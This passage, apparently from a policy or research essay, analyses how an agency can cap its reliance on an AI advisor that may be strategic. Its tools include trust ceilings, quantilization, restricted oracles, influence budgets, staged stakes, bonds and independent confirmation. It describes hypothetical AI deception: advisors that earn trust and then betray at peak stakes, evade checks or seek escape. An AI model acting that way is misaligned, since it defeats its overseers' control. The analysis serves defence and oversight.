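Even above the minimum, advice may be worth very little. The result also assumes that even a small change in belief is useful to the principal. A principal with only two options and no information of her own always needs an α above 1/2, and the agency facing its irreversible step may need 98%.

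### What the ceiling takes for granted

The model takes α as given, so the principal has to estimate it separately. As the agency found, a track record helps little with this, and an informal impression may be an even worse guide. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people held repeated conversations with an AI advisor. They learned how far to rely on it only if somebody told them the correct answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong every time persuaded them as much as one that had always been right. If the principal set α by how trustworthy an advisor feels, the ceiling would reflect the same error.

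An error in α matters less for the doctor than for the agency. If she uses 0.9 when the right figure is 0.99, she clips high reports at 0.76 instead of 0.92. For a yes-or-no choice with a threshold of 98%, the same error means giving the advisor no trust when it should get full trust.

Clipping also requires the advisor to state a probability. If it writes only "I strongly recommend proceeding", the principal would have to ask for one. The probability must also be accurate. In the model, an honest advisor's probabilities are accurate by assumption, but Arghal and colleagues found that a language model's stated confidence became less accurate when it had an incentive to win work.

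*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example showing that an honest advisor can also be underconfident. A principal thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. She knows that her advisor reports a 60% chance only when rain is certain, and a 40% chance only when rain is impossible. She should therefore read those reports as 100% and 0%. She would lose most of the information by taking them at face value, and even more by clipping them.

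The ceiling applies to one recommendation, whereas the politician's AI made its case against the aide over a month. At an α of 12/13, each report can multiply the principal's odds by 3.7. If she treated three such reports as independent evidence, her odds would rise about 52-fold. But all three come from the same advisor, and if it is misaligned, they are all false. She should apply a single ceiling to everything the advisor has told her on a question, including documents it selected or wrote. She has to form her own estimate from other sources, which the politician could not easily have done because the AI controlled much of what he read.

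### Advisors that are biased but not hostile

Many advisors that don't share the principal's aims don't want to hurt her. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a financial advisor who charges fees the client would rather not pay. They find that a principal who would delegate every possible decision needs an agent with almost exactly her values. But she can benefit from delegating one particular kind of decision to a significantly misaligned agent if it is accurate enough or gives her access to better options. The game that Arghal and colleagues study supports this. Its strategic agents bluff to earn fees, yet a user who knew that every agent was strategic should still delegate if more than 64% of them were capable. Under Dworczak and Smolin's rule, she would ignore them all because the alignment probability would be zero.

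The principal can use these gentler results only if she knows something about what the agent wants. If she knows its exact bias, she may want a quite different cap. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal whose agent always wants somewhat more than she does, such as a local manager who favours larger investments than headquarters would choose. Headquarters knows the size of the bias, b, but not how often each market condition will arise. The right investment lies between 0 and 1, the manager always prefers b more than that, and the loss is the squared gap between the actual investment and the right one. Headquarters wants to minimise the largest possible loss.

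If headquarters must fix the permitted range in advance, it can do no better than giving the manager full freedom or none. When b is 1/2, both have a worst-case loss of 1/4. Headquarters could lower the worst-case average loss to 3/16 by choosing at random, fixing the investment at 1/4 with probability one third and otherwise letting the manager choose anything from 1/2 to 1. This works because each option does well in the cases where the other does badly.

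The best rule of all lowers the loss to about 1/6. Headquarters always permits a default investment of about 0.41 and never permits anything between 0.41 and 0.59. It sometimes also offers a range above that gap, with randomly drawn limits. Headquarters leaves the gap because a manager who always wants to invest a little more would take any small increase, whether or not conditions justified it, but will make a much larger investment only when conditions are good.

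A trust region does almost the opposite, letting small movements through and limiting large ones. A principal therefore has to decide which kind of bad advice she fears. If the agency's advisor comes from a vendor that gains whenever a programme grows, she may need to watch small increases most closely. The clipping rule protects her better if she has no idea what a misaligned advisor might want.

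### Drawing at random from the better options

Quantilization limits how much a search for good options can influence a decision, without estimating alignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea, which comes from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow there. Taylor was concerned with software agents whose goals leave out something important, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top 10% or 1%.

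The same arithmetic applies to an advisor that only ranks options. Suppose the agency has 10,000 proposals of the kind its own staff make, and one of them would be a disaster. The advisor ranks them all, and the agency draws one at random from the top 1,000. Even if the advisor deliberately puts the disaster first, the agency has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of choosing it, which is ten times the risk of drawing from the whole pile. Taylor proves more generally that drawing at random from the top 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% has at most 100 times. No other strategy that keeps to the same limit does better.

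The protection depends on how safe the base distribution is. If 1 in 50 staff proposals were disastrous, drawing from the top 10% of a hostile advisor's ranking could raise the risk to 1 in 5. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. They also do badly in repeated games. If harm comes only from a particular combination of choices, two draws from the top 10% can make that combination 100 times as likely as under the base distribution, and three draws can make it 1,000 times as likely.

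*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that the method gains little over the base distribution, because any added power brings added danger. The method also needs a lot of computing, since using one option from the top thousandth means producing roughly a thousand candidates. One participant in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter described training a quantilizer as still an open problem. An agency that collects proposals and draws one by lot avoids the training problem, but the advisor can then only help it choose among ideas its staff already had. If they would never have proposed the irreversible step, it won't be among the options, even if it is sound.

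### Restricting the advisor to a list of answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) restricts what the advisor can say. The advisor is an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape human control, and that some possible answer would persuade people to release it. The paper's low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have judged safe beforehand. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no.

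The list limits harm much as quantilization does. With 32 permitted answers, the worst can do at most 32 times the expected harm of an answer picked at random from the list. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1/32 of its options has the same limit relative to its base distribution.

Answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If they can't check the first half until they have both, each oracle could supply part of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would therefore check and reward each answer before asking for the next. They also insist that an oracle's reward depend only on its current answer, because an oracle that cared about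 later rewards could build up a harmful message over several questions. An oracle's designers may be able to arrange that, but the agency can't assume it of an advisor that might be waiting for a better opportunity.

Some answers help cause the result they predict. If an oracle predicts which share will rise most and investors buy that share, their purchases alone may raise its price. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the same problem for oracles in general. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not anyone heard it.

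Other answers are hard to judge even afterwards. A funder that backs the research project an oracle recommends has nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding a second project chosen at random from the same list, and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does.

A short list of permitted answers keeps the advisor from persuading the agency with fabricated reports or one-sided arguments, but it doesn't reduce the stake. If "yes" commits the agency to the irreversible step, that one answer is enough to lose 1,000 units, so the agency also has to check what each permitted answer would lead it to do.

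## Raise reliance only in step with the stakes already verified

A trust ceiling limits how far one recommendation can sway the agency, but not how much the agency can lose by acting on it. Another kind of cap limits that possible loss to what the advisor's past advice has earned, or to somewhat more than the agency has already risked on advice it then checked.

The first version of this idea comes from websites that recommend films, books and news articles. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* summarises the Influence Limiter, an algorithm Resnick and Sami published in 2007. It deals with people who rate items dishonestly for profit. The news site Digg, for example, had a side market where anyone could pay to have an article rated highly. An attacker can often open many accounts, so closing one achieves little.

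### The influence budget

The Influence Limiter gives each rater an influence budget, which limits the harm its next rating can do and is based on how much its past ratings measurably improved predictions. The system starts with a prediction of how much a user will like an item. When a rater submits a rating, the system records how far it moves the prediction. Once the user rates the item, the system measures how much the rater's change improved or worsened the prediction's accuracy, and it raises or lowers the rater's budget by that amount. On the next item, it scales down the rater's influence until the worst harm the rating could do is no larger than the budget.

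A newcomer with no budget could never earn one, so each rater starts with a small allowance of c/n, where c is the total damage the site is willing to accept and n is the number of false accounts it wants protection against. No account can lose more than it has earned plus its allowance, so its net damage is at most c/n, and n accounts together can do at most c. The guarantee requires mild technical assumptions about the attack, but none about how many raters are honest. Raters also gain the most influence by rating honestly.

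The drawback is that the system partly ignores honest newcomers. In a simplified version, suppose that full reliance on a piece of advice gains 1 unit if the advice is sound and loses 10 if it is bad, and that partial reliance scales both figures down proportionally. With a starting budget of 1 unit, a new advisor gets 10% weight. A sound answer then earns 0.1 units, which raises the budget by 10%, and each further sound answer raises it by another 10%. After 25 sound answers, the budget passes 10 units and the advisor gets full weight. By then the principal has gained about 10 units, roughly 15 fewer than it would have gained by relying fully on the advisor from the start.

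If the allowance is ten times smaller, the advisor needs 49 sound answers and the principal forgoes about 38 units. If it is a hundred times smaller, the advisor needs 73 and the principal forgoes about 62 units. Each tenfold cut in the allowance adds about the same amount to what the principal forgoes, so the total grows with the logarithm of n/c. Resnick and Sami prove that the information their algorithm discards from each honest rater is at most of this order.

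They also prove that any method with the same guarantee must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each honest rater. Their argument uses an attacker who rates at random. A well-informed rater is right more often than a guesser, but it takes many ratings to tell them apart with confidence. Until then, a system that limits the guesser must often limit the informed rater too. If an attacker can create unlimited accounts, a safe system has to ignore every rater.

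This matters to an agency whose supplier can replace a failed advisor with a new one under another name. If the agency will accept a total loss of 10 units from newcomers and thinks it might meet 20 of them, each should start with an allowance of half a unit. If it gives every replacement a fresh allowance without counting them, its total loss has no limit.

### Applying the budget to the irreversible step

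Under the budget, an advisor earns credit only for the difference its advice made. So far the agency has assumed that it gained 1 unit from each of the 1,000 forecasts. Suppose a review finds that the agency would have made the same choice without the advisor in 880 of those cases. The advisor has then earned 120 units. Full reliance on the advisor for the irreversible step could lose 1,000 units, so the advisor gets 12% weight. If the step can be divided, the agency could run a pilot at 12% scale, with 120 units at risk and 2.4 to gain.

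The budget permits the pilot, but the agency still thinks there is a 1-in-13 chance that the advisor is strategic, and at those odds the pilot loses about 7 units on average. It is worth running only if the agency expects to learn something worth more than that loss.

Some steps can't be divided. A prediction about a film can move 12% of the way towards a rating, but an agency either signs a treaty or doesn't. The agency could draw lots and take the whole step with a probability of 12%. That would limit the expected loss from a treacherous recommendation to 120 units, but the agency would still have a 12% chance of losing the full 1,000.

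Slow outcomes can also let the total amount at risk exceed the budget. If the budget is 120 units and five recommendations awaiting results each put 120 units at risk, an advisor that betrays on all five can do 600 units of damage. The agency should therefore deduct the amount at risk from the budget when it acts on a recommendation and restore it only when it knows the outcome. A recommendation whose effects take eight years to appear would tie up its share of the budget for that long.

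The algorithm also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could place a rating to distort later predictions, and they leave the defence to future work. An AI advisor could similarly make a recommendation that is sound in itself but removes a future check, such as a reorganisation that saves money but disbands the team that reviews the advisor's forecasts. The agency would credit the savings to the advisor's budget and might never record the harm.

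### Many small successes can pay for one betrayal

Resnick and Sami say they limit net damage and do not try to prevent damage on any single item. They contrast this with a proposal for voting systems that puts a fixed limit on how far each participant can change the outcome. Their approach lets a rater with a good record gain influence over time, so the system wastes less honest information.

It works well for films, where ten good recommendations make up for a bad one, but badly for the agency. If all 1,000 forecasts really brought in 1 unit each, the advisor has a budget of 1,000, exactly enough to permit the irreversible step in full. The guarantee would still hold after a betrayal, since on paper the agency would be no worse off than if it had never had an advisor. But past gains don't necessarily make up for an irreversible loss. A fisheries agency that had saved money on patrol schedules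 for ten years could not use the savings to bring back a collapsed fish stock.

An online seller could exploit the same weakness by earning a good rating on phone cases and then taking payment for laptops it never sends. The rating would come from genuine sales, but none of them would show how the seller behaves when a single payment is large enough to be worth stealing.

The problem remains even if principals pool their experience. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, studies a large community in which people rarely get feedback on the same source twice. Two users meet at random, and each accepts or declines to deal with the other. In one example, a user can pay 1 to do someone a favour worth slightly more than 1 on average, but the favour sometimes brings no benefit. When that happens, the recipient can't tell whether the favour failed or the other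 user never did it, and onlookers can't tell whether the recipient is lying.

Christiano's protocol starts by letting everyone deal with everyone. It gives each pair a probability of being allowed to deal, and adjusts these probabilities slightly after every reported result. Honest users end up with nearly as much as if they had known one another from the start and dealt only among themselves. The later version, *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016), emphasises that this guarantee holds even if a large majority of users are malicious.

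The guarantee depends on the largest possible stake. Let ρ be the most that anyone can gain or lose in one dealing. Over k dealings per user, each dishonest user can cause honest users a total loss of at most the order of ρ × k^(2/3). Christiano proves that no protocol can bring this below the order of ρ × k^(1/2), because honest users have to lose that much to identify a dishonest one. For 1,000 dealings, ignoring constant factors, these bounds are 100ρ and about 32ρ. Such losses are tolerable if ρ is 1 unit, but if ρ is 1,000 units, even the lower bound is about 32,000 units. The 2016 version restricts every payoff to between −1 and 1, so it assumes the limit on stakes that the agency is trying to set.

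### A limit based on the largest verified stake

The agency can close this gap with a second limit. The next recommendation may put at risk no more than a fixed multiple of the largest stake at which the agency has already checked the advisor's advice. The agency also keeps the influence budget and applies whichever limit is lower.

Suppose bad advice on a routine decision could have lost at most 2 units, and the agency sets the multiple at 3. The agency may next risk 6 units on the advisor's word. If each step goes well, it may then risk 18, 54, 162, 486 and finally 1,000. Even a million more routine forecasts would not raise this limit. Under the earlier figures, the influence budget would allow a pilot with 120 units at risk, but the second limit allows only 6, or 0.6% of the full step.

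The agency can count a decision as verified only if the advice changed what the agency did and the outcome is known. A decision that would have turned out well whatever the agency chose doesn't count, because it didn't test the advice. The agency should measure the stakes by the loss it risked, which may be very different from the gain it made.

The limit also assumes that decisions of intermediate size exist. An agency with thousands of 2-unit decisions and one 1,000-unit decision has no intermediate steps between them. It must break the large decision into stages, find other grounds for taking it, or refuse. But even with stages, some harms appear only at full scale. A pilot in one district may show that a new payment system works there, but not what happens when every district depends on it.

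*Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) provides some experimental evidence on how fast to raise the stakes. Students played a prisoners' dilemma twice with the same anonymous partner. In each round, a player could either keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. The total stake across the two rounds was fixed. In some sessions a computer chose how to divide it between the rounds, and in others the players did.

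Pairs earned most when the second round was worth about one and a half to two times as much as the first. Putting more of the stake in the second round made people readier to cooperate in the first, but if the first round was worth almost nothing, players risked nothing by cooperating in it, so their partners learned nothing from it. Players who chose the split themselves tended to move towards the best one, and they cooperated more than players who were assigned the same split. The experiment supports raising the stakes by a modest multiple rather than a large one. But it involved only two rounds, played among people, some of whom cooperate on principle, so it doesn't show which multiple is safe for the agency to use with an advisor that is prepared to wait.

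A good record at one level of stakes may also be weaker evidence about the next level than it seems. In a model inspired by management consulting, Halac (2013) finds that clients and consultants do best to start with low-risk, low-return projects and move up. The chance of a breakup falls as the relationship goes on, but it may jump when they take on a riskier project.

### Why a patient advisor waits for the top

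The second limit stops an advisor from going straight from many small successes to one huge betrayal. It doesn't stop an advisor that is willing to earn trust at each higher level of stakes first.

Suppose a strategic advisor gains an amount equal to the stake when it betrays, after which the agency never listens to it again. Helping costs it nothing and earns it nothing. It values a gain in the next period at δ times the same gain today, where δ is between 0 and 1. If today's stake is S and tomorrow's will be S′, betraying today is worth S and waiting until tomorrow is worth δS′. The advisor betrays today only if

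S ≥ δS′, or equivalently S′/S ≤ 1/δ.

If the stakes rise faster than this, the advisor has a reason to keep helping. The table shows how slowly the agency would have to raise the stakes, in yearly steps, to tempt advisors with different levels of patience to betray it early.

| Value of a gain one year later (δ) | Fastest yearly growth that still tempts it to betray now | Years to go from 2 units to 1,000 at that rate |
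|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | threefold | 6 |
| 0.5 | twofold | 9 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 59 |
| 0.99 | 1% | about 620 |

An agency that triples the stakes every year will expose only advisors that value a gain next year at a third or less of the same gain this year. An advisor that values it at 90% will behave perfectly for as long as the stakes keep rising. No rate of increase is slow enough to expose an advisor that values the two equally (δ = 1).

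*Starting Small in Project Choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses a fuller version in which the agent also earns something by helping. In each period, a principal decides how much to entrust to an agent, who then cooperates or betrays, and a betrayal ends the relationship. If f is the agent's payoff from helping divided by its payoff from betrayal, the limit on growth becomes (1 − f)/δ. With δ at 0.9 and f at 5%, stakes can rise by no more than about 5.6% per period if the agent is to betray now rather than wait. With the same δ and an f of 10% or more, the agent never gains by betraying while the stakes stay level, and Hua and Watson call it a good type. A company that earns steady fees may well be a good type, but an advisor that wants something other than fees may have an f of zero.

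In one example, about 62% of agents are bad types, and δ is about 0.9. In one equilibrium, all the bad types cooperate for 29 periods while the stakes rise, then betray in the 30th, when the stakes reach their maximum. The principal therefore learns nothing from the first 29 periods about which agents to trust.

In that example, the principal's loss is limited only because the model has a maximum stake, and the same is true for the agency. If the advisor is patient, the multiple determines how long it waits before the betrayal, and the maximum determines how much is lost.

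Raising the stakes in stages does have some value against advisors of unknown patience. Suppose half of the remaining strategic advisors would betray at each stage. After 1,000 routine forecasts, the agency could accept a loss of up to 12 times the gain. Each clean stage would double that limit, to 24, 48 and then 96, which is more than the ratio of 50 that the irreversible step requires. But if every strategic advisor is patient enough to wait past all three stages, the limit stays at 12, and the agency would see the same record in both cases.

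### Keeping to a slow schedule

Hua and Watson's example also has an equilibrium in which the stakes rise so slowly that every bad agent betrays in the first period, when the principal has little to lose. This equilibrium is the best one for the principal if a betrayal harms her more than it benefits even the greediest agent, which seems likely in the agency's case.

But the slow schedule exposes bad agents only if the principal can commit to following it even after she is convinced she no longer needs it. An agent that cooperates in the first period has shown that it is good, so she wants to raise the stakes straight to the maximum instead of waiting another 28 periods. A bad agent that expects her to do so will cooperate once and betray her when the stakes reach the maximum.

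Hua and Watson then consider only equilibria that the principal would never want to revise in this way. As the periods become very short, these equilibria converge on a single pattern, in which the stakes start small and rise gradually to the maximum while bad agents drop out.

Earlier work found a similar difference between partners who can commit themselves and partners who can't. Watson's *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999) examines partnerships in which each side doubts the other and the two set the stakes jointly. Starting small survives a strong test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. In Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the best equilibria also start small, but good and bad types separate quickly, unlike in the 1999 paper.

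An agency that adopts a schedule should therefore fix it in advance and make it hard to speed up. The pressure to skip a stage will be greatest after a run of successes, when the remaining stages look like a formality. If the advisor can see the agency giving in to that pressure, it has one more reason to wait for higher stakes.

These models give more reason for optimism about cooperation than about safety. In Watson's 2002 paper and in Hua and Watson's, good parties can build a lasting relationship however suspicious they are at first. This works because the principal can start with stakes small enough that later years of cooperation outweigh an early betrayal. But the agency takes its irreversible step only once, and there may be no later years at that level to make up for the risk.

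Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, find a different pattern of stakes for a different reason. In their model, the adviser's motives are known, but the recipient may secretly be biased. The adviser tells the truth only if it expects the recipient to use the information as the adviser would want, so a biased recipient behaves well at first to keep receiving good information.

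Rising stakes give that recipient a reason to wait. Suppose there are two periods and the bias is b, measured in units of the distance between the two possible right answers. When the bias is large and the recipient's reputation is poor, the best share of the total stake to put in the second period is 4b²/(1 + 4b²). That share is 80% for a bias of 1 and 94% for a bias of 2. When the possible bias is below one half, the adviser instead does best by starting with the larger stakes.

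The growing stakes in this arrangement induce good behaviour for a time, but they aren't meant to expose a biased recipient. Atakan and colleagues find that the adviser prefers not to learn early whether the recipient is biased. In the last period, a biased recipient has no future stakes to wait for and always follows its bias. If the agency copied this pattern with its advisor, it would get good advice on the small decisions but leave most of the stake for the decision on which a strategic advisor was certain to betray it, which is the opposite of what an agency should want if it mainly fears one large loss.

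### A maximum that no record can raise

The agency therefore needs a fixed maximum as well as the two limits that grow. US law already sets one for national banks, generally restricting a bank's unsecured lending to any one borrower to 15% of its capital and surplus. A borrower that has repaid every loan for 50 years faces the same limit as a new borrower, because the limit depends on how much the bank can afford to lose.

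Suppose the agency has reserves of 2,000 units and adopts the same percentage. No recommendation could put more than 300 units at risk on the advisor's word alone. In the running example, the second limit would allow 6 units now, the influence budget 120, and the fixed maximum 300. Further success would raise the first two amounts but not the fixed maximum, so the agency could take the irreversible step in full only if something other than the advisor's record justified it.

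The right percentage depends on how many such losses the agency might suffer together. A bank that lends 15% of its capital to each of six borrowers could lose 90% of it if all six failed at once. If several departments use copies of the same AI model, they may all receive bad advice in the same month. The agency should then set one limit for the model across all departments, because the losses allowed under separate limits would add up.

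### What the supplier stands to lose

Stakes can also mean what the advisor's supplier has to lose if the advice proves bad. The supplier might post a bond, offer a warranty, buy insurance or accept legal liability. Such a promise can replace a track record. Andreoni and colleagues cite earlier research which found that voluntary "satisfaction guaranteed" policies can help when merchants and customers meet too rarely to build reputations.

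A bond serves two purposes, and the agency needs to calculate a different amount for each. The first is compensation. The agency's limit on losses is 12 times the gain, or 240 units for a gain of 20. If a step could lose 1,000 units, a bond certain to pay 760 when it went wrong would reduce the loss to 240, and the step would break even. If disputes or insolvency cut the chance of payment to 80%, the bond would have to be 950 units. Compensation doesn't help if money can't replace what the agency loses.

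The second purpose is deterrence. Suppose the supplier could gain 100 units by steering the agency towards a bad decision, and there is a 40% chance that the agency could prove it. To be deterred, the supplier must stand to lose more than 250 units, since 40% of 250 is 100. A small company may not have 250 units, and it can't lose more than it owns. Money that an independent party already holds is more reliable than a promise to pay later.

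The price of cover may also help the agency estimate the chance that the advisor is strategic. An insurer that put that chance at 1 in 13 would need about 58 units to cover a payout of 760, before its own costs. If an insurer with good access to the system offered the same cover for 8 units, it would be betting its own money that the chance was nearer 1%. The agency should still ask what the insurer based its price on, because an insurer that relied on the same 1,000 forecasts would have no better evidence about betrayal than the agency has. The agency should also check that the policy's exclusions don't rule out deliberate deception, which is the risk the agency most needs covered.

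All of these arrangements affect the company's incentives. A supplier with 760 units at risk has good reason to test its model thoroughly, watch how customers use it and warn them against relying on it for decisions it can't handle. These precautions should reduce honest errors, and the potential loss also discourages the supplier from building in a bias of its own.

A bond may not deter a model with aims that its supplier neither intended nor noticed, because the supplier pays it. The model would have to care about its supplier's money more than about whatever it hoped to gain. The supplier could also retrain or withdraw the model after a betrayal, which might matter to a model that wanted to keep its influence. But a strategic advisor is willing to give up its future influence for a large enough gain. The agency can count the bond towards compensation at full value, but it shouldn't raise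 its estimate of the probability that the model is aligned merely because the supplier has signed one.

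## Get independent confirmation before an irreversible decision

The agency's fixed maximum of 300 units keeps it from taking the irreversible step on the advisor's word alone. To take the step in full, the agency needs confirmation from a source that doesn't share the advisor's errors, motives or evidence.

### Deciding which decisions are irreversible

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, calls a decision irreversible if it commits resources or creates costs that nobody can recover or reverse. It adds that irreversibility comes in degrees. For example, after farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest may grow back that looks similar but has different ecological features.

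The agency could treat a step as irreversible if restoring the earlier position would cost more than 300 units, take more than a year, or still leave something missing that money can't replace. Publishing a secret is irreversible by this test, even though it costs nothing. Dismissing the politician's aide is also irreversible, because an aide who returns after a false accusation is unlikely to trust the politician as before.

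Several small steps can also add up to an irreversible one. If an agency lets a maintenance contract lapse, reassigns the engineers, and then sells the spare parts, it has shut down a system without deciding to. Whoever applies the test has to consider what a series of steps will lead to.

The advisor shouldn't decide which decisions count as irreversible. A strategic advisor may gain more from having a dangerous step classed as routine than from arguing for it, because routine steps don't get a second check. An impatient manager has a milder form of the same motive. The agency can list the kinds of decision it considers irreversible before any recommendation arrives. An official who doesn't answer to the step's supporters can then decide the doubtful cases. The advisor may suggest adding a decision to the list but never removing one.

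### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. If the owner develops it now, the land stays developed. If the owner waits and learns what the land is worth in its natural state, both choices are still open. The value of keeping them open is

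(average value of choosing after the facts are known) − (value of the choice that looks best on average today).

This can never be negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

The agency thinks there is a 1-in-13 chance that the advice is treacherous. If it has to decide today, it should refuse the step and get 0, because going ahead would lose 58 units on average. If it could first find out whether the advice was sound, it would go ahead 12 times out of 13 and gain 20 units each time, so waiting is worth up to 18.5 units on average.

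Waiting can be better even when acting immediately looks worthwhile. If the only danger were a 0.3% chance of honest error, immediate action would be worth about 17 units. Learning the truth first would raise that to almost 20, so the agency should still wait if the delay would lose less than 3 units.

Fisher stresses that an option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something and can still change course. Another 1,000 routine forecasts would not help the agency rule out betrayal, so waiting to collect them would be a waste of time.

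Delay can also do irreversible harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows more warming. If the agency loses 1 unit for each month of delay, a check that takes more than 18 months isn't worth waiting for, even if it is certain to settle the matter.

The importance of option value seems to vary. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests where it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. But in a survey of 158 people about improving water quality in an Iowa lake, the cost of giving up a year's learning was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

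### Making the step reversible

Sometimes the agency can pay to make a decision reversible. Suppose it wants to replace a payment system, and keeping the old one running for two years would cost 5 units. If the new system fails, the agency can switch back and lose 150 units instead of 1,000. Including the extra cost, it stands to gain 15 units or lose 155. The loss is about 10 times the gain, which is within the 12-to-1 limit that the track record supports. The agency gains about 2 units on average, without having to consult anyone else.

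Leasing land instead of selling it, or signing a contract with a break clause, works the same way. A pilot can also help if someone other than the advisor chooses the site and measures the outcome, because the results are then independent evidence.

The decision has to stay reversible until any harm from it would be noticeable. If the agency shuts down the old payment system after two years, a strategic advisor would prefer a fault that appears in the third year. The agency should also try switching back at least once, because an untested backup may not work.

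### What a second check adds

If the agency can't make the step reversible, it needs a second opinion. Suppose two checkers each wrongly approve 1% of the bad recommendations they see. If their errors are independent, both approve a bad recommendation 0.01% of the time. But if 30% of each checker's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a wrong figure in a database they both use, that cause alone makes both approve a bad recommendation 0.3% of the time, 30 times as often as independent checkers would. Adding a third checker that uses the same database would not reduce this 0.3%.

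Researchers usually report how far errors are correlated. If two checkers each have error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is r, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

With p at 1% and r at 0.3, this also comes to about 0.3%.

Independent confirmation can help much more against betrayal. Suppose the agency consults a second advisor that has an independent 1-in-13 chance of being strategic and would expose bad advice if honest. The chance that both advisors are strategic is 1 in 169, so the odds that at least one is honest are 168 to 1. If one honest advisor is enough to lead the agency to a sound version of the step, the largest acceptable loss rises from 12 times the gain to 168 times. If an honest second advisor can only block a bad step, the agency gains nothing when only the first advisor is strategic, and the limit is 156 times the gain. Both limits are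 well above the 50 times that the irreversible step requires.

A copy of the first advisor would add nothing, because it would be strategic whenever the first was. The limit would stay at 12.

Most real confirmers fall between a copy of the advisor and a fully separate advisor. Let m be the chance that the confirmer approves a bad recommendation from a strategic advisor. If the confirmer approves every sound recommendation, the agency gains with probability 12/13 and loses with probability m/13, so the largest acceptable loss is 12/m times the gain.

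| Chance that the confirmer approves treacherous advice (m) | Largest loss worth risking, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 1 in 13 | 156 |
| 24% | 50 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 100% | 12 |

The irreversible step is therefore worth taking only if the confirmer would catch at least 76% of treacherous recommendations.

Each extra check also blocks some sound advice. If two confirmers each independently reject 10% of sound recommendations and either can veto, the agency loses 19% of them. If it instead consulted three advisors with the same error rates and required two to approve, it would lose only 2.8% of the sound recommendations and pass 0.03% of the bad ones. The two-of-three rule gives less protection against betrayal, though. If each of the three has a separate 1-in-13 chance of being strategic, the odds against two or more being strategic are only about 58 to 1.

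### Mistakes that AI models share

An agency can't assume that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models and counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. In one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. In another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

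Models from the same company agreed more in these two sets, and so did more accurate models. But models from different companies could still make the same mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found across 130 models that mistakes become more similar as capability rises, even when the models come from different developers. In another experiment, nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key. They favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41%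 on a multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model 51%.

Agreement among many models can be weak evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation, the nine models are worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

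Some of those sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a few of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable disagreements. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Newer models are more accurate, but the mistakes they still make overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better response in 400 pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Across a wider group of leading models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies (0.42)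 as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

The same researchers found far less overlap between leading models and small open-weight ones, with a correlation of 0.07. The small models were right only 66% of the time, but a rough calculation from these figures suggests that a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on 3.6% of pairs, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. However, the small model would also dispute about a third of the leading model's correct answers.

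Checking an AI's advice with other AI systems may add little independent confirmation, even if they are of a different type. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels and estimated that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a separate class of AI built for making decisions.

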